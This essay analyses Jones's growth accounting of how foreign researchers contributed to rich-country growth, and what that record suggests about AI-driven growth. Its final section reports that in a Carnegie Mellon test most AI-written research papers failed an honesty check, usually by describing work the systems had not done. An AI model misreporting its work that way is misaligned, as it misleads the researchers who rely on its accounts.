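Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that growth in the rich economies would have been no lower without the larger pool, is probably wrong. American output per hour or per person grew roughly 2 percent a year after 1950, and by Jones's growth accounting, the rising number of researchers in the advanced economies contributed 1 to 1.6 percentage points of that. Most of those researchers worked in countries that were already rich, so the newcomers contributed much less. Japan probably added about 0.1 percentage points a year up to 1993, and China about the same between 2000 and 2021. These effects are far too small to see in national statistics, and the estimates come from a model that assumes research drives productivity.

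### Growth accounting with ideas

Ordinary growth accounting leaves TFP growth unexplained. Jones attributes all or most of it to research. In his semi-endogenous model, when growth is steady, ideas add γ times the growth rate of the number of researchers to the growth rate of income per person.

The number of researchers equals the number of workers times research intensity, the share of workers who do research. Growth from ideas therefore has two parts:

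growth from ideas = γ × growth in research intensity + γ × growth in the workforce

"Workforce" here means the combined workforce of all the countries that do frontier research. Only its growth can keep raising income indefinitely, because research intensity has an upper limit.

### Three estimates for the United States

Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) applied this method to 1950–93, when American output per hour grew 2 percent a year. Adults' average schooling rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years. If each extra year raises output by 7 percent, that accounts for 0.6 percentage points of annual growth. Jones counted researchers in only five countries (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom), partly because other countries had little data before the 1980s. The number of researchers grew 4.8 percent a year, and their share of the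 five countries' workers more than quadrupled. With a γ of 0.27, the value that makes the pieces add up to 2 percent, the rising share of researchers contributed 1.0 points a year and the growing workforce 0.3.

Fernald and Jones extended the period to 2007. They attributed growth of 1.61 percent a year to ideas and divided it by the 4.2 percent growth in researchers to get a γ of 0.38. With that γ, research intensity accounts for 1.2 points of the growth from ideas and the workforce for 0.4.

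In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones made a rougher estimate for GDP per person that includes two more sources of growth. The share of Americans with a job rose from about 55 to 62 percent, which added 0.2 points a year. Better use of talent, mainly because women and Black Americans faced less discrimination at work, added about 0.3. This left 1.0 points for ideas. He set γ at one third and workforce growth at 1 percent, and inferred that research intensity grew by 2 percent a year.

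| Contribution to annual growth, percentage points | Jones, 1950–93 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling and other worker skills | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Research intensity | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Workforce in research countries | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Other sources | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| γ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The first two columns break down growth in output per hour and the third breaks down growth in GDP per person, so they aren't strictly comparable. In all three, research contributed at least half of American growth, and most of that contribution came from a rising share of workers doing research.

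The estimates provide very little evidence about China's contribution. The 2002 study leaves China out, and Fernald and Jones thought its past contribution was probably negligible. The estimates show that growth would have been lower without the post-war expansion of research as a whole, but most of that expansion took place in the United States, Western Europe and Japan.

### If research had not expanded after 1950

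Jones's 2002 study also estimates what would have happened if research intensity had stopped rising in 1950 and the number of researchers had grown only as fast as the workforce, at 1 percent a year. With a γ of 0.20, productivity after fifty years would have been 32 percent below its actual trend if researchers never duplicate each other's work, and 17 percent below if they duplicate a great deal. Productivity growth would have averaged 0.7 percent a year in the first case and 1.1 percent in the second, instead of 1.5 percent. In the model, then, the extra researchers kept growth from falling, even though growth did not rise as their number increased.

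The same model can give a value for the first large newcomer, Japan. Jones (2000), in *Data Appendix for "Sources of U.S. Economic Growth"*, lists researchers by country:

| Researchers | 1950 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 159,700 | 962,700 |
| Japan | 34,800 | 526,500 |
| West Germany, France and the United Kingdom | 56,900 | 515,700 |
| All five | 251,400 | 2,004,900 |

If Japan had kept its 1950 number of researchers, the five-country total would have grown 4.2 percent a year instead of 4.8. With a γ of 0.3, that would eventually lower annual productivity growth by about 0.2 points. Because ideas build up slowly, growth from 1950 to 1993 would have been only about 0.1 points lower on average, leaving productivity in 1993 about 5 percent lower. If the three European countries had also kept their 1950 numbers, growth would have been about 0.24 points lower on average and productivity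 in 1993 would have been 10 percent lower.

Jones had no separate figures for the other countries before 1965, so he assumed that their research intensity relative to America's was the same in 1950 as in 1965. Japan may have caught up faster in the 1950s than this assumption implies, but starting the calculation in 1965 only raises its long-run contribution from 0.2 to 0.24 points.

### China's contribution since 2000

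Counting researchers in China and Russia as well as the OECD raises the growth of research employment between 2003 and 2018 only from 2.8 to 3.0 percent a year. If each point of that growth adds a third of a point to long-run income growth (γ = 1/3), including the two countries adds about 0.07 percentage points a year. Going from the United States alone, where research employment grew 2.1 percent a year, to the OECD plus China and Russia adds 0.3 points.

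The 0.07 measures only how much the pool gained because research in China and Russia grew faster than in the OECD. If Chinese research had grown at the OECD's rate, its contribution by this measure would be zero, however many researchers China had.

If the number of Chinese researchers had stayed at its 2000 level, the global pool of researchers would have grown about 2.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2021, instead of 3.7 percent. The faster growth of the actual pool adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth in the long run.

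These long-run values are upper limits for a period as short as fifteen or twenty years, because productivity responds slowly when the number of researchers starts to grow faster. With β equal to 3, no duplication of research and an initial productivity growth rate of 1 percent a year, the effect on growth after fifteen years is only about a third of its long-run size. The average effect over those fifteen years is about a fifth of the long-run size.

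| Comparison | Extra growth in researchers, points a year | Long-run effect on income growth, points a year | Average effect over first 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, China and Russia, compared with the OECD alone | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| OECD, China and Russia, compared with the United States alone | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Actual pool, compared with no growth in Chinese research after 2000 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

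The last column assumes that the two paths being compared were the same until the period began. That is wrong for the second row, because research was already growing faster in the rest of the OECD than in the United States before 2003. Some of the benefit of that earlier growth was still arriving, so the true figure is between 0.06 and 0.30.

In the third row, China's expansion raises American income by about 2 percent in 2021, and would eventually raise it by about 9 percent even if the expansion had stopped that year. The 2021 figure may be too high, because the model assumes that companies use each idea immediately and so leaves out the eight-year lag between science and patents that Barrett and colleagues found.

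### How the estimate depends on γ and on China's weight

Jones estimated γ from annual American data in 2002 and got values from about 0.05 to one third. The low values follow if the productivity slowdown was real and researchers duplicate each other's work a great deal. The long-run effects change in proportion:

| Long-run effect on growth, points a year | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.20 | γ = 0.33 | γ = 0.50 |
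|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding China and Russia to the OECD | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Adding the rest of the group to the United States | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| China's expansion after 2000 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The weight given to Chinese research matters less. If we count a Chinese researcher as 72 percent of a researcher elsewhere, in line with the citation discount in chemistry, the value of China's expansion falls from 0.40 to 0.30 points, and at half weight it falls to 0.22. The value rises to 0.56 if Chinese researchers were only catching up in 2000 and all worked at the frontier by 2021, because their effective number then grew faster than the headcount.

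Errors in the Chinese data could matter more, because the definition changed in 2009, which makes any growth rate that spans the change unreliable. The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) counts all R&D personnel, not only researchers. Their number in China and Russia together grew 6.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2015, about twice as fast as Jones's figures imply for researchers in the two countries.

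If the number of researchers there grew that fast, and they made up 30 percent of the group, the whole group grew about 4 percent a year. Including China and Russia with the OECD would then add about 0.4 points to long-run growth instead of 0.07. The personnel figures have the same break in 2009, so they can't resolve the question. But the 0.07 is an upper limit only if Jones's counts are right.

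China's contribution has probably grown since Jones's data end in 2018. According to the data site DBnomics, the number of researchers in Chinese companies grew 4.6 percent a year from 2012 to 2018 and 9.2 percent a year from 2018 to 2023. Some of this growth may not be real. In 2023 the OECD put China's R&D data for 2019–21 under review and withheld several headline indicators because of doubts about whether the spending and personnel figures were consistent.

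Two simulations that don't use Jones's model give effects of a similar size. Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the loss from a complete scientific split between the United States and China works out to 0.04 points of growth a year over twenty years. In Esposito's simulation, cutting off all foreign science removes 16 percent of the paths from American-funded research to American patents. If ideas contribute 1 point of American growth a year and that contribution fell by the same 16 percent, growth would fall by 0.16 points a year.

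### Why national growth figures can't show the effect

American productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. In Jones's annual series for 1950–93, productivity fell 3.9 percent in 1974 and rose 3.9 percent in 1984. Growth averaged 1.5 percent, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2 percentage points.

If we compared average growth in the fifteen years before China's expansion with average growth in the fifteen years after it, swings of this size would typically make the two averages differ by about 0.75 points by chance. The estimated effect of China's expansion over such a period is 0.08 points. To detect even a permanent rise of 0.3 points with the usual 95 percent confidence, we would need about 350 years of data before the rise and another 350 after it.

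That calculation treats each year's growth as independent of the last. In practice, strong years often follow weak ones as the economy recovers from a recession, so a shorter series would be enough. But 350 years is so much longer than the available record that the difference hardly matters.

Average growth over longer periods also varies by more than the effect we are looking for. Growth in GDP per person fell by about 0.7 points after 1973 and rose by 0.3 points after 1995. TFP growth fell by 0.5 points, or roughly half, after 2003, just as China was becoming a major research country. If China's research added 0.08 points a year during that slowdown, TFP growth would have fallen by 0.58 points without it, a difference too small to detect in the growth figures.

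Statistical models don't remove much of this noise. When Jones fitted his equation to annual data for 1950–93, the number of researchers and the level of productivity explained only 12 to 22 percent of the year-to-year variation in productivity growth.

The choice of productivity measure can matter more than the effect being studied. Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, American output per hour grew about 2.5 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's TFP measure, which removes the effect of working existing people and machines harder, grew only 0.07 percent, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Because the two figures measure different things, a researcher looking for the effect of foreign research could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they used.

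The pessimist's observation that growth did not rise is therefore weak evidence about how much the newcomers contributed, because growth would probably have looked much the same to us whether they had contributed nothing or as much as the model predicts.

### Three to seven times as many researchers

The future effect could be larger, because most of the world's people still live in countries that do little research. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, a seventh of the world's population. China and India each have more than that. Jones thinks the number of researchers could easily triple, or even rise sevenfold, as the world develops.

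If γ is one third, three times as many researchers would multiply income per person by 3 to the power of one third, or 1.44. Seven times as many would multiply it by 1.91. Jones assumes half of the gain arrives within a century. Incomes would then be 22 to 46 percent higher after a hundred years, which is about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The assumption that half of the eventual gain arrives in a century looks reasonable. Suppose the increase is spread evenly over the century and β is 3. If the number of researchers would otherwise have grown 1 percent a year, the model gives 0.16 percentage points of extra annual growth for a tripling and 0.32 for a sevenfold increase. If it would otherwise have grown 3 percent a year, the figures are 0.26 and 0.48.

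The estimate is more sensitive to γ. If γ is 0.20, the long-run gain is 25 percent from three times as many researchers and 48 percent from seven times as many. If γ is 0.50, the gains are 73 and 165 percent.

Even the higher of Jones's two figures is far below the extra 1.4 points that Americans would need to reach Tabarrok's million dollars per person by 2100. A boost of that size might not even raise growth above its past rate, because Jones expects the 0.7 points from rising research intensity and the 0.5 from schooling to disappear eventually. If nothing replaced them, long-run growth would fall to the workforce's contribution of about 0.3 percent a year, and new researchers in China and India would make up for only part of the loss.

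His long-run rate of 0.3 percent is not a forecast for the next few decades, because less than 1 percent of workers in the leading economies did research in 1993 and that share could keep rising for a long time. He also assumes that the workforce grows 1 percent a year, which looks too high now that birth rates in rich countries are below replacement level. A larger pool of researchers abroad would matter more if fewer young people became researchers at home.

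### What the accounting assumes

Jones notes that his estimate requires both γ and the growth rate of research intensity, but the data give only their product, the contribution of ideas to growth. If ideas contributed 1 percentage point a year, γ would be one third with 3 percent annual growth in the number of researchers, one half with 2 percent and 0.2 with 5 percent. All three combinations fit past growth equally well, but they imply very different gains from adding researchers in future.

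An independent measure of γ would solve this problem, but studies of single technologies don't readily provide one. Their estimates of β range from 0.2 to 7, and converting β into γ also requires knowing how much researchers duplicate each other's work.

A more serious objection is that the accounting can't test whether research causes growth, because Fernald and Jones assumed that it does. They calculated γ by dividing the growth they attributed to ideas by the growth in researchers. If that productivity growth had come from better management or from workers learning on the job, they would have got the same γ and drawn the same conclusion. The evidence that research raises productivity has to come from elsewhere, such as the studies of foreign research, patents and migrant scientists.

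In 2002 Jones checked how much his results depend on what the model leaves out. If a quarter of growth came from other causes, schooling and research intensity would explain at least 60 percent of growth. If research intensity grew only half as fast as measured, the two would explain 75 percent and γ would be 0.43. Moderate errors therefore don't change the main result, but Jones still assumes in these checks that research is a major source of growth.

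Jones also compared his results with a method that doesn't use γ. Many economists treat R&D as an investment and estimate its return to society, including benefits to people who didn't pay for it. These estimates run from about 20 to 50 percent a year. American R&D spending was then 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP, so it would add 0.4 to 1.25 points to annual growth. On Jones's scale, which is about one and a half times the usual one, that is 0.6 to 1.9 points. His own figures of 1.3 to 1.5 are in the upper half of that range.

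The Bureau of Labor Statistics preferred a much lower estimate of about 0.2 points. It left out federally funded R&D and assumed that R&D loses almost 9 percent of its value each year. The total contribution of research is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, even before anyone tries to divide it between countries.

A different model can also explain the same growth very differently. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, even with machines and workers improving at their actual rates. Their figures are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's answers about when machines took over each task.

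Both accounts could be right, because researchers invented the machines. If growth needs both new inventions and companies that put them to use, removing either one would remove most of that growth, and the two losses can add up to more than 100 percent of it. For the same reason, an estimate that foreign researchers added 0.1 percentage points a year to growth doesn't mean that they would have added as much in an economy that was slower to use their ideas.

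## What the episode says about how fast more intelligence becomes output

The spread of research to Asia is only weak evidence that AI will do little for growth. Growth in rich economies need not visibly rise when the pool of researchers grows by 3 or 4 percent a year, but AI could increase the effective number of researchers many times faster. How much output would follow depends on how many tasks still need people and how badly those tasks hold back the rest, and we can learn little about either from the history of human research.

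### Cowen's reading and Patel's replies

In a Bloomberg column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), Cowen used the entry of Korea, China, India and other regions into the world economy to estimate how much AI might raise growth. These regions had brought in a great deal of human intelligence, he wrote, yet American growth was lower than in the 1960s. He guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to a half of a percentage point to annual growth. Over fifty years, raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent would take an income of $80,000 per person to about $275,000 instead of $215,000.

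Cowen has stayed at the top of that range. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he repeats the half-point figure and calls it "very much a guess". According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), in May 2026 he still expected growth to rise from about 2 to 2.5 percent.

Cowen explained his reasons in an interview with Patel published in January 2025. He thinks Charles Jones's model has too few factors, because it makes growth depend almost entirely on population. As intelligence becomes plentiful, other inputs limit output more tightly, and extra intelligence adds less. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still be limited by how fast the American drug regulator approved them.

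Cowen also expects large parts of the economy to adopt AI slowly. He roughly estimates that government, health care, education and charities make up about half of the American economy, and he thinks it would take perhaps thirty years to replace organisations in these sectors that fail to use AI. When Patel asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled tomorrow, Cowen wasn't sure that growth would change noticeably.

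Patel replied that AI could supply barbershops with extra workers as easily as it supplies Google, so the slow sectors would not be short of labour. Cowen answered that other inputs could still run short. Patel then pointed to China, which grew at about 10 percent a year for decades. Cowen objected that China had started from about $200 a head. Cowen is right that this was catch-up growth, but the example still shows that a country can build factories, power stations and cities at that pace.

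Cowen believes that better institutions could speed up growth considerably and that a billion extra clever and conscientious workers would make little difference. Patel also saw a contradiction here, but the two views are consistent. If institutions are the scarcest input, improving them does more than adding to an input that is already plentiful.

Cowen was less convincing when Patel asked whether a world with a tenth of the people could have reached today's level of technology. He said no, arguing that shrinking a population does great damage but growing it doesn't bring proportional gains. But if a tenth of the population could not have got this far, the other nine tenths must have helped, and he gave no reason why further additions should stop helping. In Jones's model, the same formula covers both shrinking and growing. With γ equal to one third, a tenth as many researchers would leave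 productivity 54 percent lower, and twice as many would raise it by 26 percent.

The two economists differ less about the doubling than it seems. In Jones's model, doubling the number of researchers overnight raises productivity by about 8 percent over the first ten years, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. Chance typically moves a ten-year average of American productivity growth by about 0.6 points, so one could easily miss the change. The estimated effect of China's expansion, 0.08 points a year, would be much harder to detect.

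### The weak-link formula

Cowen's argument about other inputs has an exact form. A bottleneck, or weak link, is an input that limits total output however plentiful the others become. Jones and Tonetti measure how strongly tasks limit one another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, output can't exceed the scarcest task. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. For two groups of tasks, the formula is:

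Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + b × Z^((σ−1)/σ)

Y is total output, X is the output of the tasks that machines take over, Z is the output of the remaining tasks, and a and b are weights. If σ is below 1, the exponents are negative, so the X term shrinks to zero as X becomes infinite. Output then rises only to a limit:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of GDP before automation. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If σ is one half, the exponent is 1, and unlimited free software makes the economy 1 ÷ 0.98 times as large, or about 2 percent larger.

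We can see why by thinking of a job with steps that follow one another. If 2 of every 100 minutes go on software and that step becomes instant, the job still takes 98 minutes. The gain is larger if machines take over more tasks or if the remaining tasks are easier to replace:

| Share of GDP automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% richer | 2% richer | 6% richer |
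| 33% (about half of all paid work) | 19% richer | 50% richer | 3.4 times as rich |
| 95% | 3.6 times as rich | 20 times as rich | 8,000 times as rich |

These figures leave out the gain from moving workers and equipment freed by automation to the remaining tasks, because the formula holds the output of those tasks constant. If the freed workers and equipment could do the remaining tasks as well as those already there, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ). Free software would then make the economy 4 percent richer at a σ of one half, and automating a third of GDP would make it 78 percent richer at a σ of 0.3, instead of 19 percent. A programmer can't become an electrician overnight, so the true gain lies between the two estimates and should grow as people retrain.

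Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Computers are good evidence that the true value is below 1. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, spending should have shifted heavily towards it as it got cheaper. Yet information technology's share of the American economy has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s. The evidence is much weaker on whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6, which matters enormously when a large amount of work is automated.

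### Can the human record separate the two explanations?

Ideas getting harder to find can explain why more researchers didn't bring faster growth, since each new researcher would add less to technology. Bottlenecks can also explain it, if the economy can't make full use of better technology or researchers lack something else they need.

We can't use national growth rates to decide between the two explanations, because both predict roughly what happened. More detailed evidence suggests that both are at work. Keeping chip density growing took ever more research, so progress did become harder. The economy also gained far less from the extra computing power than its scale might suggest, as we would expect if other tasks limited output. Corn yields grew slowly even as research increased, which is evidence that new ideas became harder to find, before any problem of adopting them arose.

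The studies of migrant scientists are better evidence for bottlenecks because they compare similar kinds of talent in different conditions. The arrival of German chemists raised American patenting, while Soviet mathematicians, who faced a nearly fixed number of posts, barely raised total output in mathematics.

Fort and colleagues find more patents per dollar but less shared growth. This is also consistent with bottlenecks, though weaker knowledge spillovers between firms would have the same effect. No study has measured how much each cause contributes to the overall slowdown.

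The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle. Suppose a drug company hires twice as many chemists but can run only as many clinical trials as before. It gets fewer new drugs per chemist, which Bloom and colleagues' method would count as a fall in research productivity. Estimates of γ therefore already reflect some past bottlenecks.

But those bottlenecks arose while researchers, laboratories and equipment were all growing over decades. AI could multiply one research input within a few years while the others grow at their old pace. Bottlenecks could then be much tighter than past estimates suggest, and the post-war growth in human talent offers no comparable case.

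### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti try to combine both explanations in one model. They describe the economy as a fixed set of tasks, each of which can be done by a person or a machine. Firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. That raises output, which funds more research and produces more ideas. The remaining human tasks slow this loop. Ideas also get harder to find, at a rate corresponding to a β of 3.

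They ran the model with two speeds of automation. One matches the speed across the whole American private business sector since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like past automation in private business | Like past automation in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
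| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 |

The figures are preliminary and have changed between versions. An earlier abstract from Jones and Tonetti put the gain in 2060 at 19 percent in the slow case. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent.

When machines can do every task, the equations produce infinite income, which suggests that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it. Conversable Economist (2026) points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. If people must always do some essential task, income stays finite even in the fast case.

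Even in the slow case, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti combine the strength of all the feedbacks into a number Φ, and long-run growth is Φn ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Growth is 19 percent when Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 percent. If Φ were 0.90, it would be 9 percent, so we shouldn't put much weight on either figure. The more reliable result is that growth takes a very long time to reach its long-run rate.

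They also tried three assumptions about the distant future: that machines eventually do everything, that people always keep 3 percent of tasks, and that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow case, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth figures from the coming decades could therefore look ordinary even if growth later exploded.

The fast case begins with growth of 4.2 percent a year. American output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the economy is not yet on that path. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture.

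### Why some expect faster growth

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to several decades of data, and critics object mainly that AI has changed the process that produced those data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the most specific criticisms:

- In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever tasks were holding them back.
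- The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves the rest of the economy.
- Companies can invest in digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.
- AI may change research itself, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

The first objection is strong, because an invention would be worth most at a bottleneck. But directed research doesn't always succeed. Hospitals and schools have long had reasons to raise productivity, yet spending on them has kept growing. Coey grants that suggesting extensions to a model is much easier than building them.

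The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes its dates. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, that would not happen until the 2040s or later. After robots arrive, energy and other physical limits would hold back growth more than human labour would. The disagreement is therefore mostly about robotics, and the history of human research provides no evidence about that.

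*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) judges a very large acceleration in growth this century about as likely as not, if AI can automate nearly everything. It finds the bottleneck argument fairly weak, because even an economy limited by bottlenecks could grow a great deal before reaching its limit. The table above shows how much this room for growth depends on σ. Bottlenecks limit the level of income, and the growth rate depends on how fast the economy approaches that limit. At a σ of 0.3, automating 95 percent of GDP makes the economy 3.6 times as rich, which would add 1.3 percentage points a year to growth if it took a century and more than 6 if it took twenty years.

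Evidence from financial markets is also disputed. Cowen argued in 2025 that interest rates and share prices showed no sign that investors expected a transformation. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that investment in AI implies long-run growth of about 7 percent a year on average, with substantial risk. In their model, the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point, so normal-looking interest rates are weak evidence against fast growth. However, heavy investment reflects what investors expect from AI, and they may be wrong.

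### How AI differs from new human researchers

Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and China needed about two decades to build its research workforce. A company that has trained an AI model can run another copy as soon as it has the chips and electricity. Ekerdt and Wu found that the average ability of American researchers fell as their number grew, but this need not happen with AI, because every copy is as able as the first. Copies may think alike, though, and so repeat one another's work more than people do.

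The number of AI researchers can also grow far faster than 3 percent a year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours worked by OpenAI's research staff. As recently as June 2026, agents had done less work than people. An agent's workday is worth less than a person's, but no country's research workforce has ever grown that fast.

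A chemist in Wuhan might need a visa to join an American laboratory, and American chemists often overlook Chinese papers. But companies in rich economies can use a new AI researcher immediately, anywhere with an internet connection, so barriers between countries should block far less of the gain.

Higher output can also buy more AI researchers, because extra income can buy the chips and power stations needed to run more copies. Extra income does little to increase the population that human researchers come from, since richer countries don't have more children. The feedback from output to the number of AI researchers is the main reason Jones and Tonetti's model can produce growth that keeps accelerating.

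AI may also escape what Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, calls the burden of knowledge. As science grows, each researcher can master a smaller share of it. Jones shows that researchers have less impact when they move away from their speciality, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An AI system that has read nearly everything might combine ideas across fields more easily. If narrow expertise is one reason why ideas are getting harder to find, AI could lower β as well as raise the number of researchers.

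But a Korean engineer can walk into a factory, repair a machine and persuade a manager to change a process. Most AI systems work only on a computer, so adding more AI increases only some kinds of research effort.

### Effective researchers growing by 25 percent a year

Suppose AI makes the effective number of researchers grow by 25 percent a year, and that γ is one third. Long-run TFP growth would then be 25 × 1/3, or about 8 percent a year. We can trace the path with the transition equation from the semi-endogenous model, taking β as 3, λ as 1 and initial growth as 1 percent. Growth passes half its long-run rate after about eight years:

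| Years after the change | TFP growth per year | Productivity above its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 4% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 20% |
| 15 | 7.1% | 56% |
| 20 | 7.9% | 117% |

The human newcomers never produced an acceleration like this in the model, because they added only about a percentage point to the pool's annual growth. Even with this acceleration, we might see little at first. In the first five years, productivity growth would average about 0.7 points more than before, while chance typically moves a five-year average by 0.9 points. Over ten years, the extra growth would average 1.8 points, almost three times the typical chance variation in a ten-year average. It would therefore take a decade without faster growth, not just five years, to show that the model had failed.

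The long-run rate is proportional to γ. It would be 12.5 percent with a γ of 0.50, 5 percent with 0.20, and 1.25 percent with 0.05, the lowest of Jones's 2002 estimates.

All these figures assume that AI can do everything researchers do. If it can do only some tasks, effective research eventually grows only as fast as people can do the rest. People can concentrate on those tasks as machines take over the others. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this raises the growth rate of effective research by 1/(1−σ) times the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, or 1.43 times that rate when σ is 0.3.

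Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with the human share of tasks shrinking by 1.7 percent a year in the slow case and 4 percent in the fast one. The next table applies these rates to research, with the number of human researchers growing by 3 percent a year:

| Human share of research tasks shrinks each year by | Growth of effective research | Long-run TFP growth, γ = 0.33 | Long-run TFP growth, γ = 0.18 |
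|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 8.1% | 4.5% |

The last column corrects for possible double counting. If machines were already taking over research tasks at 1.7 percent a year in the past, effective research was growing by 5.4 percent a year rather than 3 percent. Matching past growth of 1 percent would then require a γ of about 0.18.

The human share of research tasks would have to halve about every four and a half years to sustain 25 percent growth in effective research. If it halved only once, effective research would rise to 2.7 times its previous level. With γ at one third, this would eventually raise productivity by about 39 percent, but it would not permanently raise productivity growth.

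A second bottleneck appears when the economy tries to use the ideas. Suppose new ideas raise productivity by 8 percent a year in half of the economy and by 1 percent in the half that Cowen expects to respond slowly. As output in the fast half becomes cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on the slow half, and overall growth falls:

| Years | Overall growth, σ = 0.5 | Overall growth, σ = 0.3 |
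|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Bottlenecks can therefore remove most of the acceleration, but in this example that takes a decade or more. Over the first twenty years, growth averages 3.4 percent a year with σ at 0.5 and 2.4 percent with σ at 0.3. Both are well above the 1.5 percent that Cowen's half-point gain would give.

If half of the economy didn't respond at all, productivity growth in the other half would have to rise by only one point to produce a half-point gain overall. Cowen therefore has to assume that AI spreads slowly even where regulation is light, or that it produces far fewer usable ideas than in this example. His strongest evidence for slow adoption is that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took up to forty years to spread.

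### What AI had done for research by late 2026

Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much each task depends on the others. His example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew of, but someone still has to make each material and find a use for it.

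Mathematics should be one of the first fields to speed up, because it needs no laboratory or clinical trial and a proof can be checked step by step. AI systems proved many open results in 2026, some of them famous. This is strong evidence that extra machine intelligence can produce ideas that people had failed to find, which Cowen's scepticism about a simple "intelligence lever" might have led us to doubt. It is much weaker evidence about growth, because few theorems affect production soon after they are proved.

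AI has also done well in research where a single score measures success. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment on using a weak AI model to train a stronger one. On a scale where 1 means the stronger model reached its full ability, two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic applied the winning method to one of its commercial models, it found no significant improvement.

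In a later study, covered in The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, AI systems designed training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model. The best AI method beat the proposals of experienced researchers within six hours on average. The AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. People still had to choose the goals and build the tests, and tasks like these could become bottlenecks.

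Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. AI has also done much worse when nobody told it what success would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they dropped promising directions after testing them on poor data and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. More computing time would not have fixed these problems. The test is suggestive at best, because it covered only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers.

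A larger test at Carnegie Mellon University covered fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Inc. Russia reports that nine AI systems each worked on 15 open problems, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions the specialists had set. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, usually because they described work the system hadn't done. One of the nine systems graded the papers, and scientists agreed with its judgements of quality only about two thirds of the time. Systems that worked longer did no better. The best one typically took 1.3 hours, while two that averaged 14 to 20 hours scored poorly.

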